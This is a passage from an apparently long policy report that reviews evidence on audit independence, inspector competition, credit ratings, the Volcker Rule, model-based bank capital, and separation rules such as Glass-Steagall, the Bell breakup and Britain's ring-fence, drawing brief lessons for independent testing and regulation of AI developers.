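About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than plants under the old one. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11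 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. Plants seem to have responded to the level at which severe punishment became likely, which was well above the legal limit, and better measurement could not make up for weak enforcement near that limit.

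This experiment is the closest to a controlled test of separating an inspector from the company it inspects. Random assignment made the two groups of plants alike on average, and both groups faced the same pollution limits. The repeated readings also let the researchers check actual pollution levels, which regulators can rarely do. However, the separation was only partial, because an audit firm could still sell its services to other plants.

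The main weakness is that the researchers changed several things together, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee, the repeated readings or the bonus. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but this comparison over time was not randomized. Duflo and her co-authors argue that the parts reinforce one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency, and without repeated readings a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

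They estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that the effect might fade over a longer period, for instance if the people repeating the readings began colluding with the auditors.

An AI developer that chooses and pays the firm testing its models creates the same conflict of interest. Placing outside evaluators in AI companies would not by itself remove the conflict, because the developer might still decide whom to admit and whether to renew the arrangement. The experiment supports giving those decisions to someone else and checking a random share of the evaluators' work.

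### When inspectors compete for customers

Separating inspectors from their clients matters less if inspectors would lose business by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether competition discourages leniency or encourages it, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests conducted in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Nearly all of the 11,423 licensed testing facilities were private garages, dealers and petrol stations.

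The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage could attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and the garage could also lose their repair work, which is worth far more than the test.

The researchers counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.09 after they allowed for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Only 7 percent of cars failed on average, so one more rival let through roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the effect of the average one, which suggests that even a few competitors can create this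 pressure in an industry.

Cheating is not directly visible in the test results, so Bennett and his co-authors inferred it by looking at cases where competition should have no effect. Stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and electricity companies, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Pass rates also did not rise for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

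A difference in the testing rules provides better evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes in the car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after being driven some distance. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could pass with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars but made almost no difference for the newer ones. Competition therefore weakened the limit mainly where the test was easy to manipulate, and the stricter testing rule seems to have removed most of the effect.

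New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised their pass rates by about 0.22 percentage points more than those of established garages. Newcomers had few loyal customers, and 40 percent closed within a year. Fear of losing a licence evidently did not outweigh the need for business, although the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

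Garages do not choose their locations at random, so some unmeasured difference between crowded and quiet areas could still affect the results. The fixed price may also make the effect larger than it would be in a market where firms can compete on price.

Other evidence from the car industry is consistent with this. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of emissions results fell abruptly at the legal threshold. When a state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions. The researchers used measurements more reliable than laboratory tests, which Volkswagen's cars could recognise and respond to by behaving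 differently.

### A third credit rating agency

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, but regulators and investors also use it as a bright line. Many pension funds and money market funds are allowed to hold only bonds rated investment grade, so a bond rated one step below that loses many potential buyers. The bond's issuer usually pays for the rating, as the plants in Gujarat paid for their audits.

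For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business, and many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve it. A third agency, Fitch, then grew from issuing fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how the two established agencies responded.

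As Fitch gained market share in an industry, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave companies in that industry higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative about bond yields. Standard & Poor's ratings, the only ones available for this test, also predicted default less accurately. In one version of the analysis, companies below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. The investment-grade boundary still existed, but it separated safe borrowers from risky ones much less well.

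Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that accuracy is an investment in reputation. An agency loses money today when it annoys a client with a low rating, and recovers it only if its reputation brings in profitable business later. Competition reduces those later profits, so the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. Mistakes also come to light slowly, because a bond may not come due for ten or twenty years.

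This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because Fitch didn't expand at random, and ratings might have changed in the same industries without its expansion. Becker and Milbourn therefore predicted Fitch's later share from its 1995 share alone and used the prediction in place of the actual figure. They also checked whether default had become harder to predict where Fitch grew, and found that accounting figures predicted it no worse there. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) reexamined the question with its own control for the possibility that Fitch's growth was not an independent cause. It compared the theory of competitive pressure with the view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

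Competition does not always make ratings more generous. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt between 2000 and 2016, found that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. It also found that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors who use those analysts' advice indirectly pay for it, and short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Corporate credit ratings lack both advantages, and so might assessments of whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe.

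### Risk that moves elsewhere

A company can obey a limit and still take as much risk as before. The Volcker Rule, part of the U.S. financial reform adopted in July 2010, is a good test of this because its purpose was to reduce risk. According to the Mercatus Center's *Economic Effects of the Volcker Rule*, it restricts commercial banks from trading securities for their own accounts and limits their ties to hedge funds and private equity firms. The rule's supporters did not want taxpayers, who back these banks, to pay for speculative losses.

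The Volcker Rule's trading ban still let banks buy and sell securities to serve customers or to offset risks they already carried. But a bank that buys a bond may be stocking up for its customers or betting that the price will rise, and the purchase looks the same in both cases. A simple ban therefore came to depend on judgment about a trader's purpose. Regulators had to define the difference between the two purposes, and their rule ran to about 850 pages. The Nation's *Don't Get Too Excited About the Volcker Rule* described it as dense with loopholes.

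The rule also became narrower. In 2018 Congress exempted most small banks, which probably removed little protection, since those banks had done little of the trading that worried Congress. In 2020 the regulators let banks invest again in some kinds of fund that the law had restricted, including venture capital funds.

*Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, by the economists Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte, compares American banks affected by the rule with unaffected banks in the years after its announcement. The affected banks reduced their trading books, relative to total assets, by 2.34 percent more than the others. They began well before they had to; Chung, Korte and colleagues (2015), presenting the research at a conference, did not expect full compliance before 2017.

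However, the banks' overall risk did not fall. The affected banks made the returns on their assets riskier, and Keppo and Korte found some evidence that these banks also took more risk in their remaining trading and hedged their ordinary banking business less. Keppo and Korte's explanation is that each bank has a target for total risk, so when a rule closes one source of risky profit, the bank makes up the difference from another. Similarly, in Gan's model of AI companies, developers race harder in research when a rule makes them spend more on safety.

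Falato, Iercosan and Zikes (2021), in *Banks as Regulated Traders*, reached a more favourable result. They used confidential weekly data to measure how much banks' trading profits moved with share prices, interest rates, credit, currencies and commodities. A bank whose trading profits rise and fall with the stock market is exposed to share prices, whatever it calls its trades. American banks had large exposures of this kind before the Volcker Rule and reduced them afterwards. Reporting requirements came into force in stages, which let Falato and colleagues separate the rule's effect from general market changes. They also ran placebo tests.

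The two results are compatible. Falato and his co-authors studied trading risk, mainly in shares, and found that the rule reduced the activity it targeted. Keppo and Korte studied the risk of the whole bank and found no reduction while the rule was still coming into force. If both are right, the rule limited trading but did not, at least at first, make banks safer.

Neither result is as secure as one from a randomized trial. Bui's *The effects of revenue diversification on financial stability* points out that banks could anticipate the rule during the long period regulators took to write it, so there is no clean pre-rule period for comparison. The financial crisis was also changing banks' behaviour at the time, so some of the changes might have happened without any reform.

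### Limits that rely on a company's own estimate

Banks can also meet a requirement by changing the number regulators use to measure their risk. International rules require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. A flat requirement, such as $8 of capital for every $100 lent, is easy to check but treats a loan to a sound company like a loan to a failing one. Regulators therefore let large banks estimate each loan's risk with their own statistical models and hold less capital against safer loans. If a bank changes its model so that a $100 loan counts as $50, it needs only $4 of capital for that loan, although the borrower is no more likely to repay.

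Because Germany introduced this system in stages, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans under the new and old approaches. Banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they had more to gain. In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual default rate. For loans with a true default rate of 2 percent, this would mean an estimate of 1 to 1.5 percent.

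Honest error could explain some of this. But an earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reported that loans made under the new approach had much lower risk weights than other loans, despite higher default and loss rates. It also reported that these loans had higher interest rates, and a higher rate generally means that the bank considers the loan riskier. Together with the link between underreporting and gain, this suggests that many banks understood the risk better than their official estimates implied.

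The reform was meant to tie capital requirements more closely to risk, but Behn and colleagues concluded in a summary of their research that the total credit risk of financial institutions increased. Large banks also gained at the expense of smaller ones. In a later review of the evidence, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favoured simpler measures, such as limits on a bank's total borrowing relative to its capital, combined with strong capital standards. They also noted that greater distance between banks and their supervisors reduced the banks' discretion, which fits the result from Gujarat.

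AI regulators must likewise choose between relying on a developer's own assessment of how dangerous its model is and using a simple count of training operations. The German evidence favours the count, although it is crude, when outsiders cannot check the assessment. A regulator with independent testers might reasonably choose differently.

### How far the results reach

These studies show the direction of a response more reliably than they predict its size in another industry. New York's garages had fixed prices and thousands of competitors, so the 0.07-point effect is not a good estimate for a handful of AI companies. It is more reasonable to expect that a company will skew a measurement if it gains by doing so and few outsiders can check, because companies did this in several industries with different products and regulators.

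These studies also concern harms that build up from many small failures. When a factory in Gujarat exceeds a limit, the damage is usually modest, so a reform that prevents four in five false reports is a great success. If one missed warning about an AI model could lead to a catastrophe, the false report that remains might matter more than the four that were prevented.

Rare disasters are also hard to study directly. Suppose five developers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a new limit halves that chance. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe is about 95 percent without the limit and 97.5 percent with it, so ten such years would be almost no evidence of whether the limit worked. Researchers could learn more from frequent events that come before a disaster, such as false test results or unreported safety failures, if those events do predict disasters.

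The studies also cover short periods. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, and the New York data cover four. In that time the rules stay much the same while companies adapt to them, so the studies can detect cheating and avoidance but not slower ways in which a limit weakens, such as lobbying or the failure to update a numerical limit. Those can take decades and usually affect a whole country at once, which leaves no comparison group. In *Full compliance?*, Keppo and Korte found that some eighty years after the Glass-Steagall Act, economists still did not agree on how separating commercial from investment banking had affected banks' risk.

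## Separation rules in banking and telephone service

Slow erosion is easier to see in the history of a single rule than in a study covering a few years. Three American separation rules and one British one have records long enough to check for it. The United States has ended the rules that separated banks from securities firms and local from long-distance telephone companies. Its ban on mixing banking with ordinary commerce has largely held. Britain is loosening its separation of retail from investment banking.

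### Glass-Steagall and the words "engaged principally"

Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. Two of its sections barred banks from underwriting most securities themselves (buying new shares or bonds from the issuer and reselling them to investors) and barred securities firms from taking deposits. Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from being affiliated, through common ownership, with a company "engaged principally" in underwriting or dealing in securities. J.P. Morgan chose to remain a bank, and several of its people left to found Morgan Stanley in 1935.

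*Glass-Steagall Act Modernization?* (Jackson, 1996), a briefing for Congress, lists the purposes of the separation as protecting the integrity of the banking system, preventing self-dealing and limiting stock market speculation. The most specific worry was self-dealing, in which a bank with a bad loan might have its securities affiliate sell the borrower's bonds to the public so that the proceeds could repay the loan.

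By the 1980s banks had more to gain from entering the securities business. Large companies increasingly borrowed by selling short-term notes, called commercial paper, directly to investors. Banks lost some of their safest borrowers, while securities firms earned the fees. Bankers responded with new products that resembled securities, and the separation between the two industries seemed to Jackson to be breaking down. Securities firms profited from the separation because it kept out large competitors.

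For half a century, section 20 looked like a bright-line rule. *Banks and the Securities Business*, a 1989 law article, reports that people had until recently understood it to forbid any affiliation between a bank and a securities underwriter. But the word "principally" allows another reading. Banks could already deal in "bank-eligible" securities, such as federal government bonds. An affiliate that dealt mainly in these might underwrite other securities as a sideline without being "engaged principally" in the forbidden business.

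The FDIC, the American deposit insurer, explained that court decisions on related provisions ruled out the most generous reading of Section 20, which would have allowed an affiliate any amount of underwriting below half of its business. An affiliate would break the law if underwriting was a "substantial activity". Section 20 therefore contained a standard, and the Federal Reserve had to decide what level of underwriting was substantial.

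In 1987 the Federal Reserve Board for the first time interpreted the phrase "engaged principally" to let bank affiliates underwrite ineligible securities. It approved applications by three companies that owned banks to underwrite commercial paper, certain municipal bonds, and securities backed by mortgages or consumer debts. Federal Reserve testimony describes long deliberations and a public hearing before the decision. The Board voted three to two, with its chairman, Paul Volcker, in the minority. To keep the affiliates from being "engaged principally" in underwriting ineligible securities, the Board limited revenue from those securities to 5 percent of each affiliate's total.

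OpenJurist's *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* records challenges from both sides, by the securities firms' trade association and by seven bank holding companies (companies that own banks). In 1988 the court upheld the revenue limit but struck down a separate limit on market share. The Federal Reserve had turned a vague phrase into a hard cap, and it could now change the number without asking Congress.

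The revenue limit also had a weakness, because a parent company could raise an affiliate's allowance for ineligible securities without any change in the 5 percent cap. An affiliate with total revenue of $400 million could earn $20 million from ineligible securities. If its parent moved $600 million of government bond revenue into the same affiliate, total revenue rose to $1 billion and the allowance to $50 million.

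In January 1989 the Federal Reserve extended its approvals to corporate bonds and shares, and it then began to raise the cap itself. That June it asked for comments on doubling the limit (Federal Reserve Board, *Board seeks public comment on whether to increase from 5 to 10*, 1989), and in September it adopted 10 percent. In 1996 it removed three of the firewalls, or internal barriers, that it had put between banks and their securities affiliates. FindLaw's *Removal of Three Section 20 Firewalls Enhances Opportunities for One-stop Shopping* predicted that the change would help them offer combined products. That December, the Federal Reserve Board's *Increase in securities revenue limit for section 20 subsidiaries* (1996) announced the last increase, which raised the limit to 25 percent, effective 6 March 1997.

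The cap had risen fivefold in about ten years without any change to section 20. The Federal Reserve Board's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) cites as reasons developments in the securities markets and the Board's experience of supervising the affiliates. The Board may have drawn a sound lesson from that experience, since the affiliates had operated for nearly a decade without a disaster and the first limit was partly a guess. But the record would look the same if officials were growing used to a risk that had not yet materialised, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle's damaged seals.

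Banks soon used the extra room. Bankers Trust bought the securities firm Alex. Brown in 1997. In April 1998 Citicorp, one of the largest American banks, agreed to merge with Travelers, which owned insurance companies and the securities firm Salomon Smith Barney. The Federal Reserve approved the merger that September. The law gave a newly formed bank holding company two years to shed forbidden businesses and allowed extensions of up to three more, so the merged company, Citigroup, could legally operate those businesses while it lobbied to keep them.

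Unless Congress acted before the deadline, one of the world's largest financial companies would have to sell off parts of itself. Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act in November 1999, by 90 votes to 8 in the Senate. The act repealed section 20 and the ban on banks and securities firms sharing directors, but it kept the limits on what a bank itself could do. A bank still could not underwrite most corporate shares, though its sister company could now do so without a revenue cap.

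### Whether the separation was needed

In *Capitalist Fools*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz (2009) argued that the repeal helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, mainly by bringing the risk-taking culture of investment banking into commercial banks. Citigroup is the best example for his argument. It lost heavily on securities backed by risky mortgages, and the US government put $45 billion into the company and guaranteed part of the losses on about $300 billion of its assets.

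Peter Wallison (2009), a lawyer and former Treasury official, disagreed in *Did the "Repeal" of Glass-Steagall Have Any Role in the Financial Crisis?* Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks that had not merged with large commercial banks, so they would have looked much the same if section 20 had stayed in force. Washington Mutual failed because of mortgages it had made itself. Glass-Steagall had never stopped banks from making bad home loans or buying securities made out of other lenders' loans. The repeal also made it easier for JPMorgan Chase to rescue Bear Stearns and for Bank of America to buy Merrill Lynch, though both buyers became larger as a result.

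Wallison is more convincing about the crisis as a whole, since most of the worst failures did not depend on the repeal. Stiglitz's claim about culture is harder to test, and a sharp change in 1999 seems unlikely because banks had already been expanding in securities for twelve years. Still, Citigroup might well have been smaller and less fragile if the separation had stayed in force.

There is better evidence on the problem that separation was meant to solve. Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, compared securities underwritten by banks' affiliates in the 1920s with similar ones underwritten by independent investment banks. The affiliates' securities defaulted less often, the opposite of what we would expect if banks had been unloading bad loans on the public. Investors seem to have been wary of the conflict of interest, which pushed banks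 towards safer and better-known issuers.

In a second study, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1997), Kroszner and Rajan compared banks that underwrote securities through an internal department with banks that used a separate affiliate. Investors paid less for comparable issues from internal departments, and over the 1920s banks moved towards affiliates. Banks therefore found some separation valuable enough to adopt without a law requiring it.

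Eugene White (1986), in *Before the Glass-Steagall Act*, found that about 26 percent of all national banks failed between 1930 and 1933, but only 6.5 percent of those that had securities affiliates in 1929. This gap makes it hard to blame the securities business for the wave of failures that led Congress to act. It does not prove that the business made banks safer, because the banks with affiliates were also much larger and more diversified.

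These studies weaken the case for the ban as protection against self-dealing. They are less informative about the years after 1933, because the same law created federal deposit insurance. Insured depositors have little reason to watch how a bank uses their money, so the bank can take risks that depositors in the 1920s might have punished.

### Britain's ring-fence

Britain chose a milder separation after its own banking crisis. In 2011 the Independent Commission on Banking, led by the economist John Vickers, recommended letting banks keep both retail and investment banking, but in separate companies. The resulting law requires a large banking group to put the deposits of households and small businesses in a ring-fenced bank. That bank may not do most kinds of investment banking and must be able to keep working if the rest of the group fails.

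Parliament passed the law in 2013, and it took full effect on 1 January 2019, according to HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026). The law covered groups with more than £25 billion of retail deposits. The five groups with ring-fenced banks today are Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

A banking group that crossed this line could fund its investment bank more cheaply with retail deposits. The Treasury cites research that these deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than borrowing from the markets between 2010 and 2019. At that rate, replacing £10 billion of the investment bank's market borrowing with deposits would save about £70 million a year. Depositors would face more risk, but deposit insurance and the prospect of a rescue would keep many of them from demanding a higher rate.

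The first notable exemption from the ring-fencing rules came in March 2023, when the government relaxed them so that HSBC's ring-fenced bank could buy the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, whose American parent had collapsed. Few people objected to saving the customers' deposits over a weekend, but the exemption also gave HSBC a permission that its competitors lacked.

The government loosened the general rule on 4 February 2025. It raised the deposit threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion, exempted retail-focused banks with little trading, and let ring-fenced banks offer more products. The threshold had to rise to keep the regime from becoming stricter every year, because when deposits grow along with prices and incomes, a threshold fixed in pounds catches smaller and smaller banks. That reason does not apply to the exemption or the new products, although they may have been sensible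 on their merits.

In 2025 the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, ordered another review, promising to keep the ring-fence while reforming it to support economic growth. The Treasury published the outcome in May 2026. Its main proposal, a New Growth Allowance, would let a ring-fenced bank do otherwise forbidden business worth up to 10 percent of its assets, weighted by credit risk. The Treasury estimates that this could make up to £80 billion of financing available to businesses and infrastructure. Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT consults on ring-fencing reform* (2026) reports that the July consultation kept the 10 percent figure.

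On the same day as that consultation, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, proposed dropping its rules against sharing services between a ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group, according to PwC's *HMT and PRA consult on ring-fencing reforms* (2026). A group could then share more of its technology and support staff. The PRA argues that newer rules on keeping a failing bank's services running already protect customers.

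The Treasury refused to let banking groups lend from their ring-fenced bank to their investment bank without holding capital against the loan, the change that would have done most to reunite the two businesses. Some banks had asked for it, pointing out that smaller competitors below the threshold could use deposits freely. Others feared that it would undermine depositors' confidence. The Treasury concluded that it would make each side more dependent on the other and make it harder to keep basic services going if a bank failed. It also kept the £35 billion threshold and promised to review it every three years from 2028.

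Parliament is divided over whether to keep the ring-fence. In a debate on 8 July 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), the Conservative opposition promised to repeal the regime, citing a 2022 review, led by the industry veteran Keith Skeoch, that put the cost to banks at about £1.5 billion a year. It also argued that other reforms, especially rules for dealing with a failing bank without public money, now served the same purpose. Another member replied that Skeoch himself had thought repeal a bad idea. This is consistent with the Treasury's account, which says his panel found large retail banks more resilient and recommended keeping the fence.

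Pressure also comes from outside Parliament. A&O Shearman's *UK Ring-fencing Reform* (2026) argues that ring-fencing diverts investment and weakens British banks abroad, though the law firm advises large banks and so is an interested party. LBC's *Treasury launches reforms to ease ring-fencing rules on banks* reported that NatWest and Santander welcomed the May proposals. Of the five banks, only Barclays opposed significant reform.

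Most of the 2026 proposals depend on new legislation. HM Treasury's *Ring Fencing Consultation* (2026) closed on 8 September. The bill that would give the PRA its new powers started in the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), and was in committee there in July. The Treasury plans to introduce the growth allowance only after that bill becomes law. Reeves has since left office, and her successor, John Healey, announced a higher surcharge on banks in October, according to The Business Times' *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* (2026).

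Like the Federal Reserve's revenue cap, the growth allowance is a percentage exception to a ban, which invites banks to ask for a higher percentage. The Treasury sought views on the level. The British version has some protection that section 20 lacked, because ministers would set the allowance in secondary legislation and the Treasury plans to make banks report publicly on how they use it.

### The Bell System and the regional companies

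Until 1984, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most local telephone service in the United States, nearly all long-distance service and the factories that made its equipment. People called the group the Bell System. The US Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 for using its local monopolies to hold back competitors in long-distance service and equipment.

A rival long-distance company needed the local network at both ends of a call, and AT&T could give it poor connections or overcharge it. AT&T could also book some of its long-distance costs as local ones. Because regulators based local prices on costs, local customers would then pay them. Inspectors had found this conduct hard to detect and harder to prove. A local company with no long-distance arm would have no reason to favour one carrier over another.

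AT&T settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it split off its local companies into seven independent regional companies, including Bell Atlantic and Southwestern Bell. AT&T kept its long-distance service and its factories. The settlement barred the regional companies from offering long-distance service, making telephone equipment, providing information services (selling content or data processing over the wires), and entering most businesses outside telephony. Harold Greene, a federal judge, supervised the settlement.

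A regional company could get a waiver from Greene by showing no substantial possibility that it could use its local monopoly to impede competition in the new market. The companies almost immediately began requesting waivers to enter businesses such as property and computer sales. In 1984 Greene attached conditions, including that such ventures could bring in no more than 10 percent of a company's revenue. In 1987 he removed both the restriction on businesses outside telecommunications and the 10 percent limit.

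The bans closer to the telephone network lasted longer. The Justice Department, which had brought the case, recommended in 1987 that Greene lift several of them. He kept the bans on long distance and manufacturing, and relaxed the one on information services only slightly. In 1990 an appeals court told him to reconsider the information services ban under a more permissive test. He lifted it in 1991 but made clear that he thought doing so was unwise.

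Congress ended the court's supervision with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A regional company could immediately sell long-distance service outside its own territory. To offer it within that territory, the company first had to meet a 14-point checklist in each state, showing that it had opened its local network to competitors. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, rejected several early applications. It granted the first approval to Bell Atlantic, for New York, in December 1999, and approved the last state in December 2003.

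By then the regional companies were merging. Southwestern Bell, which had renamed itself SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997, then combined with GTE, the largest local telephone company outside the old Bell System, to form Verizon in 2000. In 2005 SBC bought what remained of AT&T and took its name, and in 2006 it bought BellSouth. Verizon bought MCI, AT&T's main long-distance rival. The seven regional companies of 1984 were now part of three companies, two of which again combined local and long-distance service on a large scale.

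### Technology and lobbying

Technological change and lobbying both put pressure on these rules, often in the same years. One way to distinguish their effects is to check whether the danger a separation was meant to prevent had disappeared by the time officials relaxed the rule.

By 2005, the reason for separating local and long-distance telephone service had mostly disappeared. Fibre-optic cable had made long-distance calls cheap, mobile companies sold national calling at a flat rate, and cable companies were starting to offer telephone service over their own wires. Hardly anyone needed a separate long-distance company, and customers who disliked their local company increasingly had an alternative, so keeping the two businesses apart would have given customers little protection. However, SBC's purchase of AT&T removed a company that had been trying to compete for local customers.

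The danger remained in 1991 and 1996 because the regional companies still served nearly all local lines. The appeals court changed the test after years of pressure from the companies, which had the Justice Department's support, and the ban on information services ended as a result. The 1996 Act came out of intense lobbying by local and long-distance companies, which wanted to enter each other's markets. Because the long-distance carriers could also lobby, the checklist required the local companies to make concessions before they could enter the long-distance market.

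Glass-Steagall is a harder case. Commercial paper and computerised trading blurred the difference between loans and securities, which gave banks more to gain from crossing the line between them. That cause was technological, but no invention had changed the ability of banks with insured deposits to take risks at the public's expense. Securities disclosure laws, also from the 1930s, had reduced the risk of self-dealing long before 1987.

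Lobbying fits the timing of the repeal better than technology does. For years, Congress had considered and abandoned bills to end the separation while banks, securities firms and insurers fought over the terms. By the late 1990s the large securities firms and insurers wanted to enter banking, and most of the organised opposition disappeared. George Stigler's theory of regulation, which emphasises industry interests, predicts this outcome. Technology probably helped to change what the firms wanted, so the effects of the two causes cannot be separated.

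### Banks and ordinary commerce

American law also separates banks from commercial companies such as retailers and carmakers. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 barred companies that owned two or more banks from most other business, and a 1970 amendment extended the ban to owners of a single bank. A retailer that owned a bank might use it to deny credit to competitors or to lend to suppliers on easy terms. Public deposit insurance would then indirectly support the retailer's business.

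Companies have looked for ways around the ban ever since. The Act defined a bank as a company that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans, so in the 1980s firms such as Sears set up or bought institutions that did only one. Congress closed that loophole in 1987. Commercial companies could also own a single savings institution, but Congress barred new arrangements of that kind in 1999, in the act that repealed section 20 of Glass-Steagall. Both times, Congress let existing owners keep their institutions.

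The remaining exception is for industrial loan companies, which began as small lenders to factory workers. The 1987 law let a commercial company own one without becoming a bank holding company. These lenders hold insured deposits and operate mostly from Utah. The US Government Accountability Office's *Industrial Loan Corporations* (2005) found that their assets grew from $3.8 billion in 1987 to more than $140 billion in 2004. Financial firms such as Merrill Lynch accounted for much of the growth. Edward Kane's account of regulation predicted this kind of build-up just outside a legal boundary.

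Walmart tested the exception in 2005, when it applied to open an industrial loan company in Utah. It said it wanted only to process card payments more cheaply. Community banks feared that Walmart would then open branches in its stores, and they campaigned against the application with trade unions and small retailers. The FDIC held public hearings and then suspended decisions on such applications in 2006, and Walmart withdrew the following year. Congress imposed another pause from 2010 to 2013. In 2020 the FDIC approved new industrial loan companies for the payments company Square and the student loan company Nelnet.

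The ban therefore has a loophole, but no large American retailer has used it to build a full-service bank. This is some evidence that the ban works, though it doesn't show that the country is better off for it. Other rich countries allow more mixing of banking and commerce, but there are few large American examples to compare with theirs.

### Which lines lasted

The table counts from the year of the law or, for the telephone and British rules, the year they took effect.

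| Separation | Began | First major loosening | Ended or present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks and securities affiliates | 1933 | 1987 | Repealed in 1999, after 66 years |
| US local telephone companies and information services | 1984 | 1988 | Lifted in 1991, after 7 years |
| US local telephone companies and long distance | 1984 | 1996 | Last state opened in 2003, after 19 years |
| UK retail and investment banking | 2019 | 2025 | In force, with further loosening proposed |
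| US banking and commerce | 1956 | 1987 | In force after 70 years, with exceptions |

A rule's age alone is a poor guide to its strength. Section 20 was 54 years old when the Federal Reserve reinterpreted it, and it had survived partly because banks had prospered without securities business for much of that time. Once entering that business became valuable, the rule lasted another 12 years. The British fence has faced strong pressure from its first years, so its short life so far does not show that it is weaker than Section 20.

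Separation rules lasted longer when a well-organised group stood to lose from their removal. Thousands of community banks, with members in nearly every congressional district, have opposed letting retailers into banking. Long-distance carriers helped to delay the regional telephone companies' entry into their market. Section 20 lost this support when securities firms changed sides, and in Britain no industry of similar size benefits from the ring-fence. These groups were protecting their own business, so their support is not evidence that a rule serves the public.

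It also mattered who could change the limits. A majority of the Federal Reserve Board could raise the revenue cap, while only Congress could admit retailers to ordinary banking. When companies found gaps in that ban, Congress acted to close them in 1970, 1987 and 1999. But putting details in a statute also slows legitimate corrections. Skeoch's panel criticised the British regime as static for this reason, and the Treasury complains that even small updates take up ministers' and Parliament's time.

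In the telephone checklist, lawmakers stated in advance what the companies had to do before the long-distance ban would end, and the FCC rejected their applications until they did it. The Federal Reserve never set a comparable test for raising its cap, so a period without an accident was enough to justify each increase.

The British bill moves in the opposite direction from the checklist. It would let the PRA drop ring-fencing rules when it judges that other requirements already meet their purpose. It would also move detailed lists of forbidden activities from the statute into the PRA's rulebook, where individual banks can apply for waivers. The core of the separation would stay in law, and Parliament would have to approve each transfer of power. The strength of the rules would then depend largely on how the PRA responded to five large banks, four of which have favoured looser rules.

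## Numerical caps on bank borrowing, public deficits and pollution

A number looks harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "engaged principally", but officials can change it, as the Federal Reserve did when it raised its revenue cap from 5 to 25 percent. Numerical caps have a mixed record. American regulators have loosened a limit on bank borrowing, and European governments have often exceeded their limit on budget deficits. But American power plants have kept to a cap on sulphur dioxide emissions, and an international treaty has almost eliminated the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

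### The leverage ratio

A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total assets. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $95 of deposits and other borrowing and $5 of shareholders' capital. Its leverage ratio is 5 percent, and a loss of more than $5 would leave it unable to repay all its depositors and other lenders. A risk-based rule instead weights the same assets by their supposed risk.

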